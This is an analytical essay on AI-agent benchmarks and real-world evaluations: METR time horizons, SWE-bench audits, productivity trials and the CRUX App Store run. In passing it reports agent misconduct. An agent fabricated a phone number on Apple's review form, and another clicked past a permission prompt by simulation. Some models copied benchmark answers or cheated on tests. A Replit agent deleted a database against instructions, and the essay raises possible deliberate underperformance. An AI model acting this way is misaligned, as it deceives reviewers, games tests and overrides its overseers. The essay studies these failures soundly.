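Rubrics also include safety criteria, such as keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply. Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion. A test that checked only whether the agent finished the task would have counted these attempts as successes. However, some safety criteria partly measure completeness. In the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan for a child's school pickup, so an answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails it.

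GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. Human annotators checked a sample of its decisions on individual criteria and agreed with 89.9% of them. They upheld 186 of the 198 criteria that it had marked as passed (94%). A typical task has seven or eight criteria, so if the model's grading errors were independent, annotators would uphold every criterion in about 60% of the submissions that it passed. The true figure is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster in a few ambiguous criteria, but Koc and colleagues did not have annotators grade whole submissions.

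### What a fixed task leaves out

Designers must know in advance what good work looks like if a script is to grade it. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a task they would reject, because nobody could check the result objectively. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, since a script can compare the copy with the original. But a client is more likely to want a new game, and working out what players would enjoy is a large part of making one.

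MirrorCode, which asks agents to write large software packages from scratch, involves a similar compromise. Epoch AI says the benchmark goes beyond the usual narrow tasks but calls the setting highly structured. Agents do nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in common ones. This is good evidence that they can do more than repeat familiar code, but not that they can decide what the software should do.

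The RLI can include more open-ended projects because people grade the work, but it excludes jobs that require direct contact with a client, such as tutoring, and jobs whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. In the remaining projects, the agent receives the brief once and can't ask what the client meant by "modern", show the client a draft, or adjust if the client changes their mind.

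*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests agents on running a business, objects that tasks like GDPval's end as soon as the agent meets the goal. It argues that grading only the final product can't show whether an agent recovers from unexpected failures or learns from what it has already done. The objection is stronger for learning than for recovery. An agent that can't recover from a failure will often deliver bad work, which lowers its grade. But a test that ends at delivery can't show whether the agent would remember the client's preferences on the next job.

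Some fixed benchmarks include some of the conditions of real work. Koc and colleagues describe Gaia2, which simulates a phone whose contents keep changing while the agent works, and ClawBench, which has 153 tasks on 144 live websites. Using live websites tests agents on systems that other people run, but it makes results somewhat harder to compare.

Sun and colleagues' exam leaves out much of what professionals do before they have a clear assignment and after they hand in the result. Their claim that an agent that passed it would be ready for sustained work in the profession therefore goes too far.

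### The time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's success by how long tasks take people. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and security, and estimates the time for tasks that nobody has completed under these conditions. It then runs a model on the same tasks and looks at how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of task length. With the logarithm, each doubling counts equally, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is:

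p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

METR chooses the values of h and k that best fit the results. The 50% time horizon is h, since p is one half when t equals h. A larger k means that success falls more steeply with task length. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/k).

If h is eight hours and k is 1, the model will complete 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is two hours. If k were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be eight hours, but the 80% horizon would be half an hour. The model's own working time is separate from these task lengths, and it may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

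The best models now succeed too often for METR's tasks to measure them well. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours", and it regards higher measurements as unreliable with its current tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

The formula shows how scoring can make such a difference. With k equal to 1, a hypothetical model that completes 40% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours. If the evaluators reclassify some failures as successes and the rate rises to 80%, the horizon becomes 64 hours. At 95%, it becomes 304 hours. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond any task length METR has tested, so the estimate depends on extending the curve.

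Before METR's measure in hours became saturated, Epoch AI found that the measure's logarithm was highly correlated with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR's measure may therefore have reflected the same general progress as other benchmarks, in a unit that is easier to understand.

### Why the success rates differ

| Benchmark | Tasks | Grader | Standard | Best result |
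|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Human experts | A reasonable client would accept the work | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional projects | Mostly scripts | Full marks | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 |
| ShellBench | Everyday requests | Mostly an AI judge | Every criterion met | 62.5%, GPT-6 Astra |
| LifeVal | Everyday requests | Rubrics written by users | Apparently partial credit or an average | 80%, GPT-6 Astra |

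Some of the spread comes from differences between the models, since GPT-6 Astra is newer than the others in the table. But even one agent's scores vary widely across benchmarks. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench (a set of about 100 command-line tasks), 24.0% on Agents' Last Exam and 6.3% on the RLI.

Task length probably explains part of the difference. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models on command-line tasks that took an average of 89 minutes per run. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the tasks, and the average pass rate was 6.4%. Agents often ran out of time after making some progress, or stopped early without properly checking their work.

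Length can't be the whole explanation, though. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and half of the RLI's projects take a person less than 11.5 hours. If length alone determined success, the model would have at least an even chance of completing each of those, and so would complete at least a quarter of all the projects, but it completed 4.2%.

Many RLI projects need skills that METR's tasks hardly test. An agent may write excellent code and still produce a 3D model of a house whose design changes from one view to the next. When RLI launched, agents succeeded mainly in areas such as sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. Which model ranks higher can also depend on the kind of work. Fable 5 completed more than twice as many RLI projects as GPT-5.5 but scored slightly lower on Agents' Last Exam.

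Sun and colleagues also blame a lack of specialist knowledge. They classified the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. Agents often wrote their own scripts when a professional would have used specialist software. Only 3.8% of runs on the exam reached the five-hour limit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* instead found that agents mainly struggle to complete long tasks reliably. Both findings can be right, because an agent may run out of time on command-line work it knows how to do but lack the knowledge to design a machine part well, even with plenty of time.

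Strict grading can lower a score more than difficult work does. In ShellBench's restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. The request also required agents to name the files that supported their choice, and another 331 attempts failed only because the agents didn't do so. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 91% instead of 29%. Most people choosing a restaurant don't need the sources, though someone who has to justify an expense claim may.

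Partial credit has a similar effect on Agents' Last Exam. On the easiest group of tasks, Codex with GPT-5.5 earned an average of 64.7% of the marks but full marks on only 38.1% of tasks. The average is more useful to a professional who plans to finish what the agent started, while the share of tasks with full marks is more useful to a company that wants to hand the work over completely.

A benchmark's score also depends on how it treats repeated runs. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts on ShellBench. It passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three identical runs, but only 48.8% in all three. If every attempt at every task had an independent 62.5% chance of passing, these figures would be about 95% and 24%. Astra's successes were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which makes its results more predictable than they would be if every task had the same chance, though about a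 quarter of the tasks still gave mixed results.

Some of that inconsistency may come from the judge. When Koc and colleagues had it grade the same 40 submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. So an agent could do equally good work three times and still miss the stricter standard.

Estimates of how much scaffolds affect performance differ widely. Koc and colleagues tested 11 models in five scaffolds, and the scaffolds' average pass rates ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. But Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports a much larger effect on MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in Mac applications. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of tasks in the OpenClaw scaffold and 39.2% when it had just screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

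All five ShellBench scaffolds let the model work with files and tools, while MacAgentBench compared such a scaffold with a setup that had neither. Scaffold averages also hide differences between models. In ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code and 64.7% in another scaffold, Hermes. For a company choosing a scaffold for one model, that model's results are more useful than the scaffold's average.

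OpenClaw also comes with ready-made recipes for common chores. On the MacAgentBench tasks that matched a recipe, Opus 4.6 scored 89.4% in OpenClaw, compared with 55.9% for a plain screenshot agent. On tasks without a recipe, the advantage disappeared, and most models did worse in OpenClaw than with screenshots alone. The 73.7% score is therefore a poor predictor of performance in an office whose chores have no recipes.

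## Studies that compare benchmark scores with real use

Some researchers have tested directly whether a benchmark score predicts how useful a system will be. They have asked professionals to regrade work that an automatic test had passed, audited the tests, and measured what people get done with AI tools. Most of the evidence comes from programming. In an open-source software project, a contributor proposes a change as a pull request, and a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) decides whether to merge it.

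### Would a maintainer accept the code?

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, nearly all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The pull requests covered three projects and 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. They came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

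Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, to 43 for pytest, a testing tool. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

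The adjustment is based on 47 patches, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR leaves out of its confidence intervals. The average gap would still be about 16 points at one end of that range and about 30 at the other.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke something else. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Claude Opus 4 was mostly in code quality. METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the patch after reading the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections.

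The time horizon also depends heavily on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes on these problems when graded by the automatic tests, but only about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers' decisions. METR found weaker evidence that the gap between the two graders' results was growing, by 9.6 points a year, but the trend was not statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release.

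An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used harder tasks and found worse results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken the maintainers of two large projects an average of 1.3 hours each. It passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes.

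Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its core functionality, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. In the 2026 study, METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests. The original human patches in that study were also smaller, changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. The rise from none to about half is therefore weak evidence of how fast the models improved.

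A patch that nobody would merge as submitted can still save time. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair one of the 15 submissions, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Writing the change from scratch took about 78 minutes. On those figures, a developer would save time if instructing the agent and waiting for it took less than 36 minutes. METR calls its repair estimates very rough, and the people who originally wrote the code didn't make them.

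### Tests that reject correct work

An automatic test can also fail good code, and then the benchmark understates what a model can do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

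In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description doesn't mention, so a model that fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

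The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved none of them could score at most about 84%, and the record at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about six percentage points. In one case, its reasoning showed knowledge of the software release that introduced the parameter the tests required. Flawed tests can therefore lower the same score that contamination raises.

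The two studies of SWE-bench Verified seem to conflict partly because they examined different samples. OpenAI audited problems that a model tended to fail, where it was likely to find tests that were too strict. METR mostly reviewed patches that had passed, where it could find only tests that were too lenient. METR also had maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems, and they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. That sample was small, and METR didn't choose it for difficulty. A patch can also be wrong even if the test it fails is flawed.

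In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly flawed. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five assigned to each task, classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

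Some of these flaws make a task easier. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Another 25% or so had other main flaws, most of which make a task unfairly hard. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, had a similar result, finding that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

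If the engineers are right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound. A model that scores 80.3% must then have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Lenient tests probably account for many of those passes, but the model may also have guessed an unstated requirement or known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. A fixed adjustment to scores can't correct for all this, because models differ in how much they remember and how readily they look up the answer.

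### Accuracy and reliability

Even a perfectly graded test can mislead if it reports only an average. Rabanser and colleagues combined several measures, each running from 0 to 1, and found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability.

| Group | Measure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in their mix of actions |
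| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Faults, environment, wording | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
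| Predictability | Discrimination | The chance that a success had a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, in tasks that had any |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, which is measured by the Brier score. They report safety separately because an agent that causes a disaster in 1% of its tasks would still have an excellent average.

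An agent can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, which means that its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, an agent that says it is 80% confident after every task and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the 20% of answers that are wrong. Recent models have become better calibrated on both benchmarks in the study, but their discrimination on GAIA has not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it has got worse.

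To test robustness, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the data format, and introduced faults at a rate of 20%. Most models handled the faults and new formats well but varied widely in how they responded to rewording. An agent might recover from a broken database connection and then fail because a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Agents also tended to choose similar actions across runs but take them in a different order.

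The Brier score used by Rabanser and colleagues depends partly on accuracy, although they describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that always gives its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time, even though its confidence never distinguishes the tasks it fails from those it completes. Some of the modest gain in reliability may therefore have come from the rise in accuracy, in which case the underlying improvement in reliability was even smaller than the overall score suggests.

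This study is less direct evidence about real use than METR's, because its agents worked only in benchmarks. The researchers argue that their measures could have given early warning of several real failures, such as when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. That is plausible, but they matched the measures to these failures afterwards and didn't run them on the systems involved. They also relied on a language model to judge safety.

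Benchmark errors also distort measures of reliability. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Nearly every model looked more predictable on the corrected set, since an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### Programmers' time and output

METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), measured what happens when people use AI, which regrading a patch doesn't do. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When developers used AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it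 had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

METR later pointed out that the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Those scores are compatible with the trial's result, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt as zero and doesn't subtract the time a developer would lose on it. A passing patch can also take up a developer's time if they have to document it and tidy the code. But the trial was small, and its result applies to experts working on mature projects with models that are now old.

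METR has since found this kind of trial harder to run. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one problem is that developers expect AI to speed up certain tasks. If they keep those tasks out of a trial because they might have to do them by hand, the trial will miss the work AI helps with most. Many developers also now run several agents at once, and when the agents work on different tasks, it is hard to measure how long each task took.

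He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm gave developers strong reasons to use AI. It paid for AI coding tools without limits on use, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

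The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase would have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was that using the tools multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the gain grew with use.

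The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the gain ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lower estimates weren't significant at the 5% level. The gain was larger in newer parts of the code (44%) than in parts from before 2022 (12%, not significant). This difference fits METR's finding of a slowdown in mature projects, though the firm's developers also had newer models and more practice than those in METR's study.

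Developers whose managers count pull requests can also raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues checked for this and found that the median pull request had instead grown from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that developers were inflating the count, but they don't show that the extra code was worth having.

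Much of the burden fell on code reviewers. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. On those figures, the number of pull requests per developer that drew a written comment rose only from about eight a month to nine. Automated reviewers took over much of the remaining review work. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, but He and colleagues say this measure can miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

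It isn't clear that review suffers this much elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. By the end of the study period, 17% of their pull requests showed traces of AI, compared with about 90% at He and colleagues' company. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few heavy users of AI account for most of the gap.

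The company's records could have shown whether better benchmark scores lead to more output, since three leading Claude models came out during the study. He and colleagues looked for a jump in pull requests after each release. They also ran the test on an invented release date in August 2025, when no new model had appeared, and found an effect just as large. So they couldn't separate the contribution of better models from the general rise in AI use.

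More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Before a release, someone still has to decide what to build, check that the parts work together and agree that the result is ready. Users also want only so much new software.

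### Novices in a laboratory

AI models do well on written biology tests, which has raised concern that they could help untrained people with dangerous laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned some to use AI models from mid-2025 and the rest to use only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

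The two groups were about the same size, and roughly four people succeeded in one and five in the other. The 95% margin of error on the difference in success rates is about ±7.5 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate or made success much less likely, but it does rule out that these models turned most novices into competent laboratory workers.

A written test leaves out the physical part of the job. A novice can read an accurate explanation of how to keep cells alive and still contaminate them, and may not know what to ask when something goes wrong. The low success rate in both groups suggests that these difficulties mattered more than access to information. More capable models might help more with them, for example by recognising a mistake in a photograph, but the trial can't show how much difference that would make.

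### Which gaps a benchmark could close

Benchmark designers could capture most of the code quality that automatic tests miss by giving agents the project's standards, requiring documentation and tests, and having several maintainers grade the results. One maintainer per patch isn't enough, because METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Designers could also let the agent revise its work after a review, as a human contributor would. This would be slower and more expensive than running tests. AI judges would be cheaper, and METR notes that if they can also provide good feedback in training, the gap between passing tests and writing mergeable code may shrink.

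Engineers can more easily avoid tests that reject correct work if they write tasks specifically for a benchmark. Programmers usually write the tests in a pull request to check one particular solution, and have no reason to allow for others. OpenAI now recommends new benchmarks written by experienced developers, and has found that AI agents can help find faulty tasks. Measuring a model's unreliability is easier still, since it mostly takes repeated runs and reworded instructions.

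Human review is harder to include. A benchmark could count the minutes people spend on a change from first request to merge, and METR suggests a similar study comparing how long agents and humans take to produce a finished patch. But the result would depend on how closely reviewers check the work. At He and colleagues' company, changes went through with less human attention than before, so the agents would have looked better on this measure partly because people were checking less.

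No test of a model working alone can show whether people will download the finished program, or whether a novice's cells will survive. To find out, researchers need to observe people using the system, preferably with a comparison group without it. These studies take so long that the models are often out of date before the results appear. The comparison group may also be unwilling to work without AI, as METR found with its developers.

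## Single real-world tasks studied in depth

An open-world evaluation is quicker to run than a study comparing people working with and without AI, and it records far more about how the agent worked, but it usually has no comparison group. In spring 2026, Kapoor and colleagues launched CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project to run these evaluations regularly, starting with the App Store experiment.

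### Getting an app into the App Store

The researchers asked for a simple app because they wanted to test how the agent handled the paperwork more than how well it programmed. To publish an iPhone app, a developer has to sign it with Apple certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in questionnaires and answer any objections from Apple's reviewers. The agent had to do everything except the steps Apple reserves for people, such as setting up the developer account. The run would count as a success if the app reached the store. The researchers also recorded how often they had to help.

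Claude Opus 4.6 ran in the OpenClaw scaffold on a virtual Mac, with almost unrestricted permissions and its own email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model costs. Two dry runs followed to find faults in the scaffold, and both stopped before submission to avoid adding to Apple's queue. When a command stalled in these runs because the Mac was waiting for permission, the agent took a screenshot and simulated a mouse click on "Allow".

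In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. During that time, people stepped in five times, as Kapoor and colleagues explain in the essay version.

| What people did | Why | Could the agent have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a two-factor login prompt | Apple blocks simulated clicks on such prompts | No |
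| Logged in to the developer account | Apple's requirements | No |
| Restarted OpenClaw | The scaffold crashed | No |
| Approved the app's release | Apple's policy | No |
| Helped when the agent couldn't find its login details | The agent had lost track of them | Yes |

The researchers had already given the agent the login details that it couldn't find. When it asked for help, a team member suggested using them again. The agent searched its memory, found a stored access key where it expected one, and used the key to keep checking the app's status without logging in. Kapoor and colleagues call this a problem of memory management, not a gap in capability, because the agent got access once prompted. That distinction seems strained, because an agent doing a ten-day job has to keep track of what it has been told. Poor memory is also the weakness that the targeted tests of GPT-5 found.

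Whether the crash should count against the agent is also debatable. Kapoor and colleagues classed it as an infrastructure failure and flagged this as a judgement call. But if an agent includes its scaffold as well as its model, then the agent crashed, and a customer using OpenClaw would have had to restart it too. Excluding the crash makes sense for judging what Opus 4.6 can do at its best, but not for judging how long OpenClaw can run unattended.

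### What a pass or a fail would have hidden

A benchmark that allowed no help would have failed this run at the two-factor prompt, while one that checked only whether the app was in the store would have passed it. Neither score would have shown that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's review form, using a plausible one from a range reserved for fiction. It could have asked the researchers, as it did about the login details. Apple approved the app, and the researchers discovered the made-up number only when they later reviewed the logs.

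Writing and submitting the app cost about $25, while checking whether Apple had approved it cost about $975. According to the logs, the checks were expensive because the researchers had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty, and because it at first loaded the whole record of the job for each check. Partway through, without being told to, the agent began handing the checks to subagents (helpers with much less to read) and keeping shorter daily notes. The cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

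At $35 an hour, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400. If both methods had steady hourly rates, the agent must have switched to the cheaper one after about eight hours to keep the total near $975. Using the cheaper method throughout, with a check every half hour, would have cost about $120 for the whole wait, so the $1,000 total is a poor guide to what the job has to cost.

The finished app works, but its sound switch does nothing and its screenshot in the store has visible formatting errors. The essay's summary omits these flaws and counts only two errors, the lost login details and the phone number. Apple's reviewers still approved the app, so real-world judges aren't necessarily strict. The software maintainers in METR's study were harder to satisfy than the automatic tests, but Apple's reviewers were probably easier to satisfy than a customer who wanted sound.

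Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might use agents to submit apps by the thousand. At $25 each, writing and submitting a thousand apps would cost $25,000, and a spammer would have to do the setup only once. The warning about cost is reasonable, but the experiment is weaker evidence that Apple would approve such apps. Apple's reviewers raised no objections to this app, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could answer them. Reviewers might also treat the hundredth breathing app from one account differently from the first.

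### Telling the agent about the test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. CRUX told its agent about the test instead of trying to hide it, partly because hiding a test gets harder with each generation of models. The project also publishes its plans and results, so a future agent could find a description of the test while working on it.

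Telling the agent also let the researchers explain the rules. They said they would count avoidable requests for help, but that the agent could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Without these rules, it might have struggled alone and looked less capable than it was.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a model's awareness of being tested mainly threatens tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. A model might behave well only because it thinks someone is watching, but thinking so doesn't make it able to publish an app. This argument holds for successes, but if the agent had failed, the evaluators would have had to consider whether it was underperforming on purpose.

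The argument also doesn't cover the agent's conduct, as recorded in the logs. The researchers suspect that it may have invented the phone number because they had said they were counting requests for help. An ordinary customer wouldn't have said that, so the run is weak evidence of how often the agent would invent a number in ordinary use.

Evaluators could test the warning's effect fairly cheaply, because the agent filled in the form before the expensive wait began. They could use a copy of Apple's form and repeat the first 45 minutes twenty times with the warning and twenty times without it. At $25 a run, this would cost about as much as the original experiment.

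### The C compiler

The best-documented of the earlier projects is the C compiler from February 2026. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines of code in Rust. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build the video game Doom and, for three processor families, Linux 6.9, the core of an operating system. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

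Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' changes, and a new session started. The new session had no memory of the last, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on their progress.

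This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to share out. When the agents moved on to compiling Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents got no further than one. Carlini solved the problem with a test program that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result worked, the bug was in other files. If it didn't, the program could recompile some of the selected files with GCC to narrow down the fault. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files.

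Carlini says the agents worked without active human intervention, and nobody wrote the compiler's code for them. But he says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the environment that kept them on track, and he came up with the idea that got them past their worst obstacle. The project is good evidence that agents can do weeks of programming when an expert builds them nearly perfect tests, but much weaker evidence that they could do the same for a client who can't write such tests.

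The compiler also fell short of Carlini's request for one that produces efficient programs and doesn't rely on other software. Even with all its optimisations on, its output is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off. On one family of processors, Linux needs a small piece of start-up code that must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program.

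Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed sharply about the project because it didn't clearly specify what it was measuring. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics complained that, without extra setup, the compiler failed on "hello world", the first program most students write. Kapoor and colleagues' criticism is a little harsh on Carlini. He says in his report that he wanted to find out what models can just barely do, and he lists most of the faults above and warns that the compiler can't yet replace a real one. However, a reader who saw only that it had compiled Linux could easily miss all that.

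### What outsiders found in the compiler

Anthropic released the code and its full history, so other experts could check its claims. Lattner (2026), who built the compiler Clang, reviewed the design in *The Claude C Compiler*. He called it a competent textbook implementation, the kind a strong team of undergraduates might produce early in a project, and saw nothing new in it. He also thought several design choices were aimed at passing the tests, and expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside the tests.

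Lattner also qualifies the claim that the agents worked "from scratch." Carlini calls the work a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. Lattner says that Claude's training data clearly included the code of GCC and LLVM, another established compiler project, and that Claude in effect translated large parts of both into Rust. He doesn't hold this against the agents, since he learned from GCC himself. But it makes the project weaker evidence of how agents would handle a program that nobody has written before.

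Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools for finding compiler bugs, tested a concern like Lattner's. The tools generate random programs and check whether the compiled versions behave correctly. In a user's earlier test, the compiler had silently miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr found more failures, cut each one down to a few lines, and gave it to OpenAI's Codex to fix. After 11 fixes, he ran each tool overnight, for about 200,000 tests, and neither found another error.

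This supports part of Lattner's judgement. The compiler did fail on unfamiliar programs, and Regehr calls its bugs surface-level mistakes that a serious compiler wouldn't contain, such as treating an unsigned number as if it could be negative. But if the agents had built the compiler just to pass their tests, 11 fixes would probably not have been enough. The random programs use only part of the C language, so more bugs surely remain. Regehr finds the compiler impressive at some level, but says people who work on production compilers wouldn't consider it even a useful prototype.

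Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to write a compiler that could pass large test suites, but its compiler couldn't compile any large real project, while Opus 4.6's could. Repeating the project makes it more useful for following progress than most case studies, and cutting off the internet kept later models from looking up more than earlier ones. But the finished compiler is now public, so a future model may have trained on it.

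### Project Vend and the shop that followed

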